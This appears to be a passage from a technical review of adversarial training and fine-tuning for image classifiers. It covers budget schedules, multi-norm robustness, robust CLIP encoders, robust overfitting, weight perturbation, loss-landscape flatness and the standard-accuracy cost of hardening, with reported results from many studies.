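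Rawat, Sinn and Buesser (2021), in *Automated Robustness with Adversarial Training as a Post-Processing Step*, reported a different failure. They used an automated search to find and train a good ordinary network for each task, then trained it adversarially. Training often collapsed when they kept half or all of each batch adversarial throughout. It was also unstable on many datasets when they started with a large budget such as 16/255. They avoided both problems by doubling the budget in stages from 1/255 to 16/255 and gradually raising the adversarial share of each batch from zero to a half.

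With those changes, the CIFAR-10 network's standard accuracy fell from 93.3% to 82.8%, and its robust accuracy rose from zero to 46.4%. The hardening took about two days, while a search for robust networks from the beginning took about fourteen. Results on other tasks varied widely. On German traffic signs, robust accuracy rose from 40.8% to 68.5% and standard accuracy barely changed. On Food101, a set of food photographs, standard accuracy fell from 42.5% to 29.8%, and robust accuracy reached only 6.2%. Rawat and colleagues suspect that Food101 has too few images per class. They measured robust accuracy with PGD from the ART library, where Cinà and colleagues later found a weak version of a related attack, so the true robust accuracies could be lower.

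### Raising the budget gradually

A larger study, *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025), supports the gentle start and explains some of the disagreement. It adapted six networks that had only ordinary pretraining to each of five new tasks: recognising aircraft models, car models, bird species, dog breeds and everyday objects. Each network got a new final layer for the task, and all its weights could change. The usual method, which uses full-budget attacks from the first batch, often kept the network from learning the task at all. Fine-tuned this way at a budget of 4/255, a Swin transformer, a modern type of image network, recognised only 7.7% of unaltered aircraft images.

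The training curves show that fine-tuning with full attacks at 4/255 delayed learning. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the new task rose from the first epoch. With the attacks, it stayed near its minimum for about 10 of the 50 epochs on everyday objects, 25 on cars and more than 30 on aircraft. Longer delays went with lower final accuracy, with a correlation above 90%.

Their remedy starts with ordinary fine-tuning and then raises the budget in a straight line. With a target budget of ε, the budget at epoch t is:

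- 0 before epoch 12
- ε × (t − 12) / 25 from epoch 12 to epoch 37
- ε from epoch 37 to epoch 50

If the target is 8/255, the attack at epoch 22 can therefore move each pixel by up to 3.2/255. Each cell below gives the Swin transformer's standard accuracy, then its accuracy under a ten-step Auto-PGD attack, in per cent.

| Task | Budget | Full attack throughout | Rising attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 4/255 | 80.0 / 57.2 | 85.4 / 56.4 |
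| Cars | 4/255 | 60.2 / 29.7 | 84.7 / 43.2 |
| Aircraft | 4/255 | 7.7 / 4.8 | 73.8 / 32.0 |
| Everyday objects | 8/255 | 68.9 / 38.1 | 80.3 / 38.7 |
| Cars | 8/255 | 13.2 / 5.6 | 78.0 / 23.5 |
| Aircraft | 8/255 | 4.2 / 2.7 | 69.2 / 22.4 |

The schedule fixes runs that would otherwise fail. Where the full attack already worked, as it did for everyday objects, the schedule mostly improved standard accuracy and left robust accuracy about the same. Across all networks and tasks, the full attack gave higher robust accuracy in 9 of 30 cases at 4/255 and in 2 of 30 at 8/255.

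Ngnawé and colleagues prefer to judge the schedule by "expected robustness", the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target. The schedule won every comparison at 8/255 on this measure. The measure suits a model that faces a mixture of altered and unaltered images, but it is less suitable for security because an attacker chooses the budget and has no reason to pick a small one. Their main results come from ten steps of Auto-PGD, and they ran the full AutoAttack only for the Swin transformer.

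The results most relevant to the earlier disagreement come from varying the schedule. When training jumped straight from ordinary training to the full budget, accuracy fell back to where it had started and did not recover, unless the jump came early. Raising the budget from the first epoch worked nearly as well as waiting, as long as the rise was slow.

These results suggest that a trained model is a usable starting point, but the first adversarial updates can destroy what it has learned. An easy task, a small budget, a low initial learning rate, or a slowly rising budget reduces this danger. Jeddi and colleagues could use the full attack immediately because they started with a low learning rate and had a small budget on ImageNet and only ten classes in CIFAR-10. Rawat and colleagues worked with varied tasks and large budgets, and needed to raise the budget gradually. That schedule seems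 to lead the weights to a different minimum of the adversarial loss, where the loss on ordinary images is also low. When Gupta and colleagues switched to adversarial training late, they applied the full attack abruptly, with a learning rate too low for the network to recover. This explanation of the differing results is plausible but not established, because nobody has tested all these factors in one experiment.

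A classifier being patched for the task it already performs has a trained final layer and good standard accuracy, which the twelve ordinary epochs in Ngnawé and colleagues' schedule are meant to provide. Its owner can presumably skip those epochs and start raising the budget at once. An automatic version of the schedule works on this principle. Once accuracy on held-out images stops improving, it raises the budget steadily until the end of the run. On aircraft at 4/255, it gave the Swin transformer 73.3% standard and 29.4% robust accuracy, slightly below the hand-set schedule.

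The gradual rise reduces the compute that the repair saves. With seven attack steps, each of the schedule's 38 adversarial epochs takes eight passes, which brings the total to 316 in the units used above. That is nearly three times the compute of ten epochs with ten-step PGD, though still a seventh of 2,200.

### Starting from a model that is already robust

The case for short fine-tuning is much stronger when the existing model has already been adversarially trained. Such a model usually resists only attacks within the threat model it was trained on. Croce and Hein tested a small network trained against l-infinity changes of 8/255. It kept 48.1% accuracy under those attacks but only 7.7% under an l1 limit of 12, which restricts the sum of all pixel changes and so allows large changes to a few pixels. They wanted the network to resist l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks together, measured by the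 share of images it classifies correctly under all three.

Attacking every batch with l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks would take roughly three times the compute. Croce and Hein avoid this with an argument about linear classifiers. A linear classifier has a flat decision boundary, so if no change in the l1 ball or the l-infinity ball crosses it, no weighted average of two such changes can cross it either. At the CIFAR-10 budgets, the two balls together contain every change with an l2 length up to about 0.22, but the averages include every change up to about 0.6. The usual l2 budget is 0.5, so a linear classifier that resists the l1 and l-infinity attacks also resists l2 attacks.

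Deep networks are not linear, so the argument is only a guide to what might work. The paper's method, E-AT (extreme norms adversarial training), uses one attack per batch, either l1 or l-infinity, and is more likely to pick the one that has recently fooled the network more often. After three epochs of fine-tuning, the small network's combined accuracy rose from 7.7% to 42.2%. Its accuracy under l2 attacks rose from 59.8% to 68.1%, although fine-tuning included no l2 attacks. Training from scratch with the same method for 80 epochs gave almost the same combined accuracy, 42.4%.

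The method also works for much larger networks. Croce and Hein took one of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks then available and raised its combined accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2% in three epochs, the best published result at the time. On ImageNet, a single epoch of about 13.5 hours raised the combined accuracy of a small transformer called XCiT from 2.7% to 26.7%. It also lowered the network's standard accuracy from 72.8% to 68.0% and its existing l-infinity robustness from 41.7% to 36.4%.

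They also ran E-AT on an ordinary network of the same design, which gives one of the few direct comparisons between the two starting points. They evaluated both with two versions of Auto-PGD, a tougher test than the one Jeddi and colleagues used. All figures are percentages.

| Starting model | Epochs of E-AT | Standard accuracy | l-infinity accuracy | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 94.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
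| Ordinary | 3 | 66.6 | 29.9 | 29.8 |
| Ordinary | 15 | 76.0 | 40.2 | 40.0 |
| l-infinity robust | 0 | 83.7 | 48.1 | 7.7 |
| l-infinity robust | 3 | 82.3 | 43.4 | 41.2 |
| l-infinity robust | 15 | 84.6 | 44.9 | 43.2 |

After 15 epochs, the ordinary network came within about three points of the robust one in combined accuracy, but its standard accuracy was more than eight points lower. Its standard accuracy had fallen by 18 points, far more than that of the fine-tuned networks in Jeddi and colleagues' study. Resisting three kinds of attack is a harder goal, and the network is smaller. Croce and Hein also used neither a slow start nor a rising budget, so a better schedule might shrink the gap.

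Ngnawé and colleagues found that raising the perturbation budget on a schedule during fine-tuning closes most of the gap in standard accuracy between ordinary and adversarially pretrained networks, but often not the gap in robust accuracy. On aircraft images at 4/255, an ordinary ConvNeXt reached 78.4% standard and 38.0% robust accuracy with the rising budget. A ConvNeXt with adversarial pretraining reached 78.3% and 62.0% with a fixed budget. The schedule did little for networks that were already robust. It raised their standard accuracy but usually lowered their robust accuracy somewhat.

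A robust starting model matters even more when the owner retrains only the final layer. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) ranked fine-tuning set-ups by their places across many tests. Among set-ups that trained only the final layer, the top eight all began with adversarially pretrained networks. The final layer can only recombine the features that the rest of the network supplies, so if a faint change to the image can badly distort those features, no recombination will fully correct for it.

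It is therefore worth checking whether someone has already published a robust model for a similar task. RobustBench offers many robust models for download. Training one from scratch requires the full adversarial training that a patch is supposed to avoid, but once it exists, anyone can extend it with little compute.

### Pretrained image encoders

Many owners download an encoder, a large network that turns an image into a list of features, and add a small classifier on top. One popular encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on hundreds of millions of images with captions. CLIP gives an image and a matching caption similar features, so it can classify an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", without training on the task. Few users could afford to repeat CLIP's training, let alone with attacks in every batch, so for most, fine-tuning is the only realistic way to change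 the weights.

Two well-known methods do this for CLIP's image encoder and leave the text side alone. TeCoA uses labelled images. It attacks each image, then adjusts the encoder so that the features of the attacked image match the text features of the correct label. FARE needs no labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, f₀, and trains the new encoder, f, on this objective:

minimise over f the average, over all x, of [ the maximum over δ in S of ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖² ]

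In FARE, the attacker searches for the image change that moves the features furthest from the original encoder's, and training reduces that distance. Because the new features of an image should stay close to the old ones, systems built on the original encoder may work with the new one without modification. This makes FARE unusually close to a software patch, where users replace one component and keep the rest. TeCoA has a more direct goal, but its repair is tied to the labels used in fine-tuning.

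CLIP encoders can fail badly when fine-tuning uses the full perturbation budget from the start. In Ngnawé and colleagues' experiments, a CLIP encoder with a ConvNeXt design recognised only 2.8% of unaltered cars after fine-tuning with a fixed budget of 4/255. When the budget rose gradually, it recognised 90.9% of unaltered cars and 74.1% under attack, compared with 68.4% under attack for a ConvNeXt with adversarial pretraining. On aircraft, the adversarially pretrained network did much better, with 62.0% to the CLIP encoder's 50.7%. The encoders also differ in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of robust pretraining, but it counts against the view, common in earlier work, that robust pretraining is indispensable.

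An attacker can also download the public encoder and use it to find a change to the input that misleads many of the classifiers built on it, without knowing what they classify. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, quote results for an earlier defence, Gen-AF. Gen-AF raised robust accuracy from 35.6% to 62.3% but lowered standard accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%, and users had to repeat the tuning for every new task.

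Their alternative, ZePAD, fine-tunes two different public encoders on attacked images and trains a third encoder on the owner's clean images. Each encoder has its own classifier, and the system chooses between the classifiers' predictions based on their confidence. The third encoder should be more confident on clean images and the other two on attacked ones. For encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, standard accuracy on traffic signs rose from an average of 79.2% to 94.5%, presumably in large part because the system now included an encoder trained on traffic signs. "Zero-sacrifice" is still an overstatement, because in the same results standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 3.8 points with one of the eleven types of encoder.

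The bigger doubt is that Lei and colleagues assume an attacker who crafts changes on the public encoder and relies on them carrying over to the defended system. Someone who knew how ZePAD works could attack the clean-image encoder directly. PGD produces high confidence in the wrong label, which would make the system favour that encoder's answer. Until someone tries this attack and it fails, the robust accuracies apply only to attackers who don't know about the defence.

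### Does the gain survive later fine-tuning?

Owners keep updating their models as new data arrives, usually by ordinary fine-tuning. If each update reduced the model's robustness, they would have to reapply the patch. There is less evidence on whether this happens than there should be.

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked robust accuracy throughout ordinary fine-tuning. They adapted a vision transformer to five image tasks with seven fine-tuning methods, and attacked it every 50 updates in the early stages with PGD at a budget of 1/255. On a set of everyday objects, standard accuracy climbed to about 90% within 1,000 updates. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% by update 400, then fell to about 10%. Their explanation is that the network first adapts the general features it already has, then gains the last few points of accuracy from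 patterns that predict the label but are easy to disturb.

The decline was somewhat slower with methods that train small added parts in or around the network's attention layers, which combine information from different areas of the image. Across all five tasks, the best of these methods balanced standard and robust accuracy better than changing every weight or changing only the final layer. Li and colleagues also offer a simple linear model in which changing more weights makes a classifier more fragile, but its algebra treats a feature whose weight has doubled as two independent features. Doubling every weight would leave every label unchanged, so only the measurements support the claim.

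Their transformer had never been adversarially trained, and they leave adversarially trained models to future work. The study therefore shows that ordinary fine-tuning can erode the little robustness a model has without adversarial training, but it does not measure how quickly a model loses the robustness that adversarial training adds.

John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, promise a broader test, but they too start only from ordinary models. Their attacks also look faulty. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to turn every image the same grey. An attack that did this would hold any classifier to 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, yet the lowest accuracy they report under PGD is 14% to 23%, depending on the network. For one network, random noise did about as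 much damage as PGD. These are signs of a failing attack, so the figures are weak evidence about robustness.

Croce and Hein's experiments come closest to a direct answer, although they were designed to study something else. They fine-tuned the large CIFAR-10 network with 65.6% l-infinity accuracy for three epochs against l1 attacks alone. Its l1 accuracy rose from 8.1% to 70.2%, a record at the time, and its standard accuracy rose slightly too. But its l-infinity accuracy fell to 33.9%, so three epochs removed nearly half of the original protection even though every batch was adversarial. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't train the network to resist any attack, so it seems unlikely to preserve more of that protection, though a very small update might.

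An owner who expects to update a hardened model can freeze most of its weights and retrain only the final layer, which protects the robust features but limits how much the model can learn. Alternatively, the owner can use adversarial training for every update. With ten-step PGD, each future update then takes eleven times as many passes, and the computation for the first ten epochs doesn't include this.

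## What happens to the loss landscape when a classifier is hardened?

Adversarial training makes a classifier's loss change more slowly as the image changes, as robustness requires. It also makes the loss harder to minimise, because the adversarial examples shift whenever the weights do. Distinguishing the loss surface over images from the one over weights helps explain why a short fine-tuning run can fail at the start and why a long run can lose robustness towards the end.

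### Two surfaces and three ways to measure them

The loss L(θ, x, y) depends on the weights θ and the image x. The input landscape, which the attacker explores, is the loss as a function of the image with the weights fixed. The weight landscape, which the trainer explores, is the loss as a function of the weights with the images fixed. Nobody can plot either landscape in full, because an image has thousands of pixel values and a network has millions of weights.

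The simplest way to see part of the landscape is to plot the loss along a line through the current point. Derivatives describe the shape near that point more compactly. The gradient gives the slope, and the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, gives the curvature. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the surface bends most. For the weight landscape, researchers also perturb the weights by a limited amount and record how much the loss rises.

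For a hardened classifier, the relevant landscape shows how the adversarial loss, meaning the loss after an attack, varies with the weights. Each point on it needs a fresh attack, because an image change that fools one set of weights may fail against another. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) argues that earlier studies found no link between flatness and robustness because they reused adversarial examples.

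### How adversarial training flattens the input landscape

For a small change δ to the image, the loss is roughly

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient with respect to the pixels and H is the Hessian. Under an l-infinity limit of ε, the middle term is at most ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g. This is the sum that decided how far an attacker could shift the score of a linear classifier, with the gradient in place of the weights.

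*Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization* (Li and Spratling, 2022) uses this expansion to explain the flattening. PGD tends to give each pixel change the same sign as its gradient entry, so most of the products summed in g·δ are positive. The trainer's update reduces those products by shrinking the gradient entries. Adversarial training therefore acts like ordinary training with an added penalty on slope and curvature.

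On CIFAR-10, the average gradient sum was 276.0 after ordinary training and 30.9 after adversarial training with ten-step PGD. A curvature measure based on the 20 largest Hessian eigenvalues fell from 17.22 to 0.117. At a budget of 8/255, the slope alone would let an attacker add about 8.7 to the ordinary network's loss but only about 1.0 to the hardened network's. For comparison, a classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3. The estimate for the ordinary network is crude because its loss surface curves considerably over that distance, but the difference between the two networks is large.

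As the staircase function showed, though, a small gradient alone does not prove that a classifier is robust.

### Why the weights become harder to train

In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) attribute the difficulty to abrupt changes in the worst-case input. Their simplest illustration has one weight θ, one input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). Ordinary training keeps making θ more negative, and the loss falls towards zero.

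Now suppose an attacker can move x by up to ε. The worst input is 1 + ε when θ is positive and 1 − ε when θ is negative. This switch makes the slope of the adversarial loss jump at θ = 0, from (1 − ε)/2 just to the left to (1 + ε)/2 just to the right. With ε = 0.6, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, so the loss has a kink at zero but training can still decrease θ past it. With ε = 1.2, the slopes are −0.1 and 1.1. The loss then rises in both directions from zero, so training settles at θ = 0, which gives every input the same score. Liu and colleagues prove that something similar happens to any linear classifier when ε is large enough.

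Deep networks have far more places where the worst-case input can jump. For a smooth loss, Liu and colleagues bound how much the gradient of the adversarial loss can differ between two sets of weights:

‖∇L_ε(θ₁) − ∇L_ε(θ₂)‖ ≤ A·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εB

The constants A and B describe how quickly the gradient changes with the weights and with the input. In ordinary training ε is zero, so nearby weights have nearly equal gradients. Under attack, the term 2εB remains however close the weights are. This effect is called gradient scattering. A direction that lowers the loss at one point may raise it a short step further on.

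Researchers moved the weights of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks equal distances in opposite directions and attacked both versions. When the weights moved along a random direction, the two attacks changed the images in much the same way. When they moved along the direction of greatest curvature, the attacks differed sharply and the robust error rose.

They then trained networks from random weights with budgets from zero to 8/255. During the first 2,000 updates, larger budgets gave smaller gradients, and the weights stayed closer to their starting values. Part of the reason may be "dead" units, which output zero for every image. Adversarial training favours dead units because they are immune to attack. But if a whole layer dies, the network gives every image the same label and no gradient reaches the layers before it. This is more likely in small networks, which may be why some of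 Mądry and colleagues' collapsed.

By the last 2,000 updates the pattern had reversed. The gradient had almost vanished in ordinary training, but it was larger for larger budgets, so the weights were still oscillating. The Hessian eigenvalues were also larger, which Liu and colleagues took to mean that large budgets lead to sharper minima.

The evidence on sharpness is weaker than the rest because measured sharpness depends on the scale of the weights. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, rescaled a network's weights without affecting its robustness. Its largest eigenvalue fell from 1,990 to 505 when they scaled the network up by a factor of two, and rose to 7,936 when they scaled it down by the same factor. Liu and colleagues corrected their eigenvalues for the size of the loss but not the weights, so a difference in scale could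 account for some of the apparent sharpness.

### Raising the budget in cycles

If a large budget makes the loss landscape hard to descend early in training, a natural remedy is to start with a small one. Liu and colleagues raise the budget to the target either linearly, as Ngnawé and colleagues later did for fine-tuning, or along a cosine curve. Liu and colleagues' full method, periodic adversarial scheduling, also resets the budget and the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150 of a 200-epoch run. It saves a model at the end of each of the three periods and combines the models' predictions.

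The figures below are for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with robust accuracy measured by 100 steps of Auto-PGD using the cross-entropy loss.

| Final classifier | Budget | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Constant | 81.4 | 42.7 |
| One model | Linear warm-up | 81.5 | 44.3 |
| Three models combined | Constant | 79.0 | 49.7 |
| Three models combined | Linear warm-up | 79.7 | 50.3 |

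Warm-up added 1.6 points of robust accuracy to the single model and 0.6 to the combination. The resets and the combining of models added six or seven points. Liu and colleagues' description of the periodic scheme as free of computational overhead is true only of training, because the finished system has to run three networks on every image.

For a VGG network, an older design, warm-up raised standard accuracy from 71.8% to 76.4% and robust accuracy by less than half a point. Ngnawé and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning wherever the full attack already worked. The results on handwritten digits are less trustworthy because Square Attack did more damage there than any gradient-based attack, which is a symptom of masked gradients.

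### Starting from an ordinary minimum

Liu and colleagues started from random weights, so their results apply to fine-tuning only by inference. A trained classifier has already left the plateau where random networks get stuck. But its weights minimise the ordinary loss, and their adversarial loss at 8/255 is very high. The first attacked batches will probably produce large gradients, and scattering makes those gradients unreliable beyond a short step. That would explain why a sudden jump to the full perturbation budget undid the earlier training in Ngnawé and colleagues' runs.

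When the perturbation budget rises slowly, each new adversarial loss differs only slightly from the last, so weights that suit one budget nearly suit the next. Jeddi and colleagues' recipe starts with a low learning rate as a precaution, but this may not fully substitute for raising the budget slowly. In Liu and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, warming up the learning rate did not bring the benefits of warming up the budget. Confirming the explanation would require tracking gradients and curvature through a fine-tuning run that fails and one that succeeds.

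A related question is whether fine-tuning reaches the same region of the weight landscape as adversarial training from scratch. Mode connectivity offers a way to find out. Two trained networks are connected if a path between their weights keeps the loss low all the way along. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, used the curve

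φ(t) = (1 − t)²·w₁ + 2t(1 − t)·c + t²·w₂

which runs from the weights w₁ at t = 0 to the weights w₂ at t = 1. They trained the control point c to lower the average loss along the curve.

They connected an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to an adversarially trained one in this way. The standard loss had no barrier along the path, but when they attacked nine networks along it with PGD at 8/255, the adversarial loss did. The adversarial loss also had a barrier between two adversarially trained networks. Along these paths, the adversarial loss rose and fell with the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the inputs, so the less robust networks also had more sharply curved input landscapes.

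Zhao and colleagues had trained the path on the standard loss, so the hill does not prove that robust networks occupy isolated valleys. When they used adversarial training for the path, they could find a robust one between two robust networks. Part of the barrier also comes from the arbitrary order of units within a layer. Two units can swap places, along with their weights, without changing any output, but the swap moves the network to a different point in weight space. *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020) matched corresponding units before drawing the path, which greatly reduced the barrier between adversarially trained CIFAR-100 networks without sacrificing standard accuracy.

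Neither of these studies compares the weights reached by fine-tuning with those reached from scratch, so they don't answer the question. A direct test would align the units of both networks and measure the adversarial loss along a path between the two sets of weights. The fine-tuned network would probably need little alignment with the original, since its units start in the same order.

Zhao and colleagues used a path as a patch for a different fault, the backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted through altered training images, that makes a network give a chosen label whenever a small trigger appears. They joined two backdoored CIFAR-10 networks with a path trained on 2,500 clean images. A network a tenth of the way along had 88% standard accuracy, and the trigger worked on 1.1% of images. Fine-tuning on the same clean images gave 84% accuracy, and the trigger worked on 1.5% of images.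 Their paths trained on the standard loss contained essentially no network more robust to ordinary adversarial examples than the adversarially trained networks at the ends.

### Robust overfitting

Even when the early epochs go well, robust accuracy on test images can fall later in training, which Jeddi and colleagues' short schedule is meant to avoid. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) studied this fall in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and called it robust overfitting. They found it on every dataset they tried, although ordinary training seldom has a similar problem. On CIFAR-10, the fall began shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. The robust accuracies below are for PGD attacks under l-infinity limits.

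| Data | Budget | Best during training (%) | End of training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

Early stopping was the most effective remedy. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its peak, matched the 56.6% reported for TRADES, and Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could account for nearly all the gains claimed by newer algorithms. The best figures in the table are slightly optimistic because the peak was chosen on the test images. An owner should choose it on separate held-out images.

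Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the decline, and none reached as high a peak as a single abrupt cut. This suggests that ten-epoch fine-tuning works partly because it ends before much robust overfitting can happen, and not only because of the shape of its schedule.

Li and Spratling offer one explanation for the decline. As training continues, the input landscape becomes more curved again, and ten-step PGD finds a smaller share of the damage that a 50-step attack can do. Weaker attacks flatten the landscape less, so it curves further. To test this, they weakened the training attacks, for instance by reversing some of the pixel changes, and the curvature rose. They then added a penalty on the difference between a network's logits for an image and for its attacked copy. This raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 40.4% to 45.1% at the end of training and from 46.5% to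 48.7% at its peak, but lowered standard accuracy by about two points.

### Attacking the weights as well as the images

Another explanation is the sharpness of the weight landscape. The adversarial loss has a slightly different shape on test images than on training images, so its lowest point is at different weights. The sharper the training minimum, the more this small displacement can raise the test loss. Wu and colleagues followed a network through 200 epochs of adversarial training and found that its weight landscape stayed flat until robust accuracy peaked at epoch 103, then grew steadily sharper. By the end, the network resisted attacks on 84% of its training images but only 43% of test images.

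They therefore designed adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) to keep the landscape flat during training. It perturbs the images and the weights together:

minimise over w the maximum over v of [ the average, over all (x, y), of the maximum over x′ of L(w + v, x′, y) ]

Each x′ must lie within the usual budget of its original image. In every layer l, the weight change must satisfy ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖, with γ typically around 0.005. A relative limit makes sense because multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten can leave the network's outputs unchanged.

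The trainer first uses PGD to attack the images in a batch. It then takes one gradient step that moves the weights in the direction that most raises the loss on the whole batch. It computes the update at these perturbed weights, applies it, and removes the perturbation. The extra step adds about 8% to the training time.

On CIFAR-10, AWP raised the peak robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD from 52.8% to 55.4%. It raised robust accuracy at the end of training even more, from 44.4% to 54.7%, which removed almost all of the late decline. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a larger network, already pretrained with additional data, for 50 epochs, AWP raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 54.9% to 57.4% and also raised standard accuracy slightly. AWP is therefore a plausible addition to a longer fine-tuning run, though a ten-epoch run has less overfitting to prevent.

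### Does flat mean robust?

Wu and colleagues found that a classifier with a flatter weight landscape is not always more robust. Early stopping gave the flattest landscape of the methods they compared but not the highest robust accuracy, because the network had not yet learned to resist attacks on many of its training images. Raising γ to 0.02 flattened the landscape further but lowered robust accuracy.

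Stutz and colleagues measured flatness numerically instead of judging it visually. Their average-case measure is the rise in adversarial loss when the weights move in a random direction, with a fresh attack computed after each move. Their worst-case measure uses the most damaging weight change found within a much smaller range. Both limit the change relative to each layer's weights, so rescaling the network doesn't affect the result. Across their CIFAR-10 models, low adversarial loss on test images had a correlation of 0.85 with average-case flatness but only 0.54 with worst-case flatness, which is closer to what AWP targets.

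Much of the relationship between flatness and robustness seems to reflect overfitting. Stutz and colleagues trained their models without early stopping by default, and their least robust group averaged 39.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, against 45.7% for the most robust group. With early stopping, the averages were 45.6% and 46.4%. A sharp landscape is therefore a good indication that a network has trained too long, but flatness is less useful for predicting which of two networks stopped at the right time is more robust. Entropy-SGD, which seeks flat minima, produced the flattest network on the average-case measure, but its robust accuracy was only 41.4%.

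There is also a theoretical limit to what flatness can guarantee. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, start from the fact that a linear layer multiplies weights by inputs, so some changes to its input have the same effect as a change to its weights. If the loss tolerates the weight change, it must tolerate the matching input change. They apply this to the last layer of a deep network, whose inputs are the features computed by the earlier layers, and limit how fast those features can change with the image. For a change of length δ, the rise in loss is then at most

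a·κ·δ² + b·δ³

where κ measures the sharpness of the last layer's landscape at that image, and a and b are constants for the network. Lowering κ extends the distance over which the loss is sure to stay low. Even at κ = 0 the second term remains, so that distance has a ceiling. Flatness therefore implies robustness near the image where someone measured it, but not throughout a given attack budget. Walter and colleagues do not present the bound as a practical certificate.

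Their formula for κ also implies that the loss is flat where the network is confident, whether or not its prediction is correct. The formula contains the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes, where p is the probability that the network gives each class. This sum is 0.5 for two equally likely classes and about 0.02 for probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01.

Two experiments support this. In the first, Walter and colleagues multiplied the last layer's weights by up to 50, which increases confidence without changing the predicted class. The loss then stayed almost constant for longer during each attack before rising sharply. The landscape had become flatter, but the adversarial examples were still there. In the second, they measured sharpness during PGD attacks at 8/255. Sharpness peaked near the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero as the image moved into a region where the network was confidently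 wrong, which they call the "uncanny valley".

These results are consistent with those of Stutz and colleagues, who measured the flatness of the adversarial loss and did not expect flatness in the standard loss to predict robustness. Walter and colleagues studied the standard loss. An owner could check its flatness without running any attack, but the result can be misleading.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) perturbs the weights much as AWP does but trains on unaltered images, so researchers can use it to test what flattening achieves without adversarial examples. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) compared SAM with adversarial training on CIFAR-100, measuring robust accuracy with AutoAttack under an l2 limit of 32/255, a quarter of the usual value.

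| Training | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.5 | 11.4 |
| SAM | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| Adversarial, l2 budget 16/255 | 74.3 | 57.9 |
| Adversarial, l2 budget 128/255 | 64.2 | 57.5 |

SAM more than doubled robust accuracy and improved standard accuracy, so flattening the weight landscape does bring some robustness. But adversarial training with a very small budget brought more than twice as much robustness, while lowering standard accuracy by about two points. Zhang and colleagues tested image classifiers only at small budgets like this one, so we can't conclude from their results that SAM helps at 8/255. The size of the gain is also uncertain in places. For one SAM setting on CIFAR-10, they report robust accuracy of 47.8% in one table and 57.8% in another.

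They trained most of their networks from scratch, but they also used SAM to fine-tune a pretrained language model that classifies film reviews for three epochs. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, SAM lowered the success rate of one word-substitution attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and of another from 84.1% to 74.5%. Accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed about the same. SAM may therefore be worth using in routine updates when the owner would not otherwise train on attacks, but the second attack still succeeded about three times in four.

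## Why does standard accuracy fall, and by how much?

Adversarial training usually lowers an ordinary classifier's standard accuracy. Across published models, the average loss is roughly 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the data and the threat model. An attacker can easily reverse some of the patterns that help a classifier label ordinary images, so some of the loss may be unavoidable, though researchers disagree about how much.

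### The measured loss

Papers on robust models rarely report how accurate the same network would have been after ordinary training. *VanillaBench* provides that comparison for 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard. Its baselines include the best and median ordinary models on a public leaderboard, the best ordinary model available when each robust model appeared, and an ordinary network with the same architecture. Only the same-architecture baseline comes close to isolating the effect of adversarial training, because the others also compare older architectures with newer ones. The last three columns give the average accuracy loss in percentage points.

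| Data and budget | Robust models | Mean standard accuracy (%) | Loss against best ordinary model | Loss against matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

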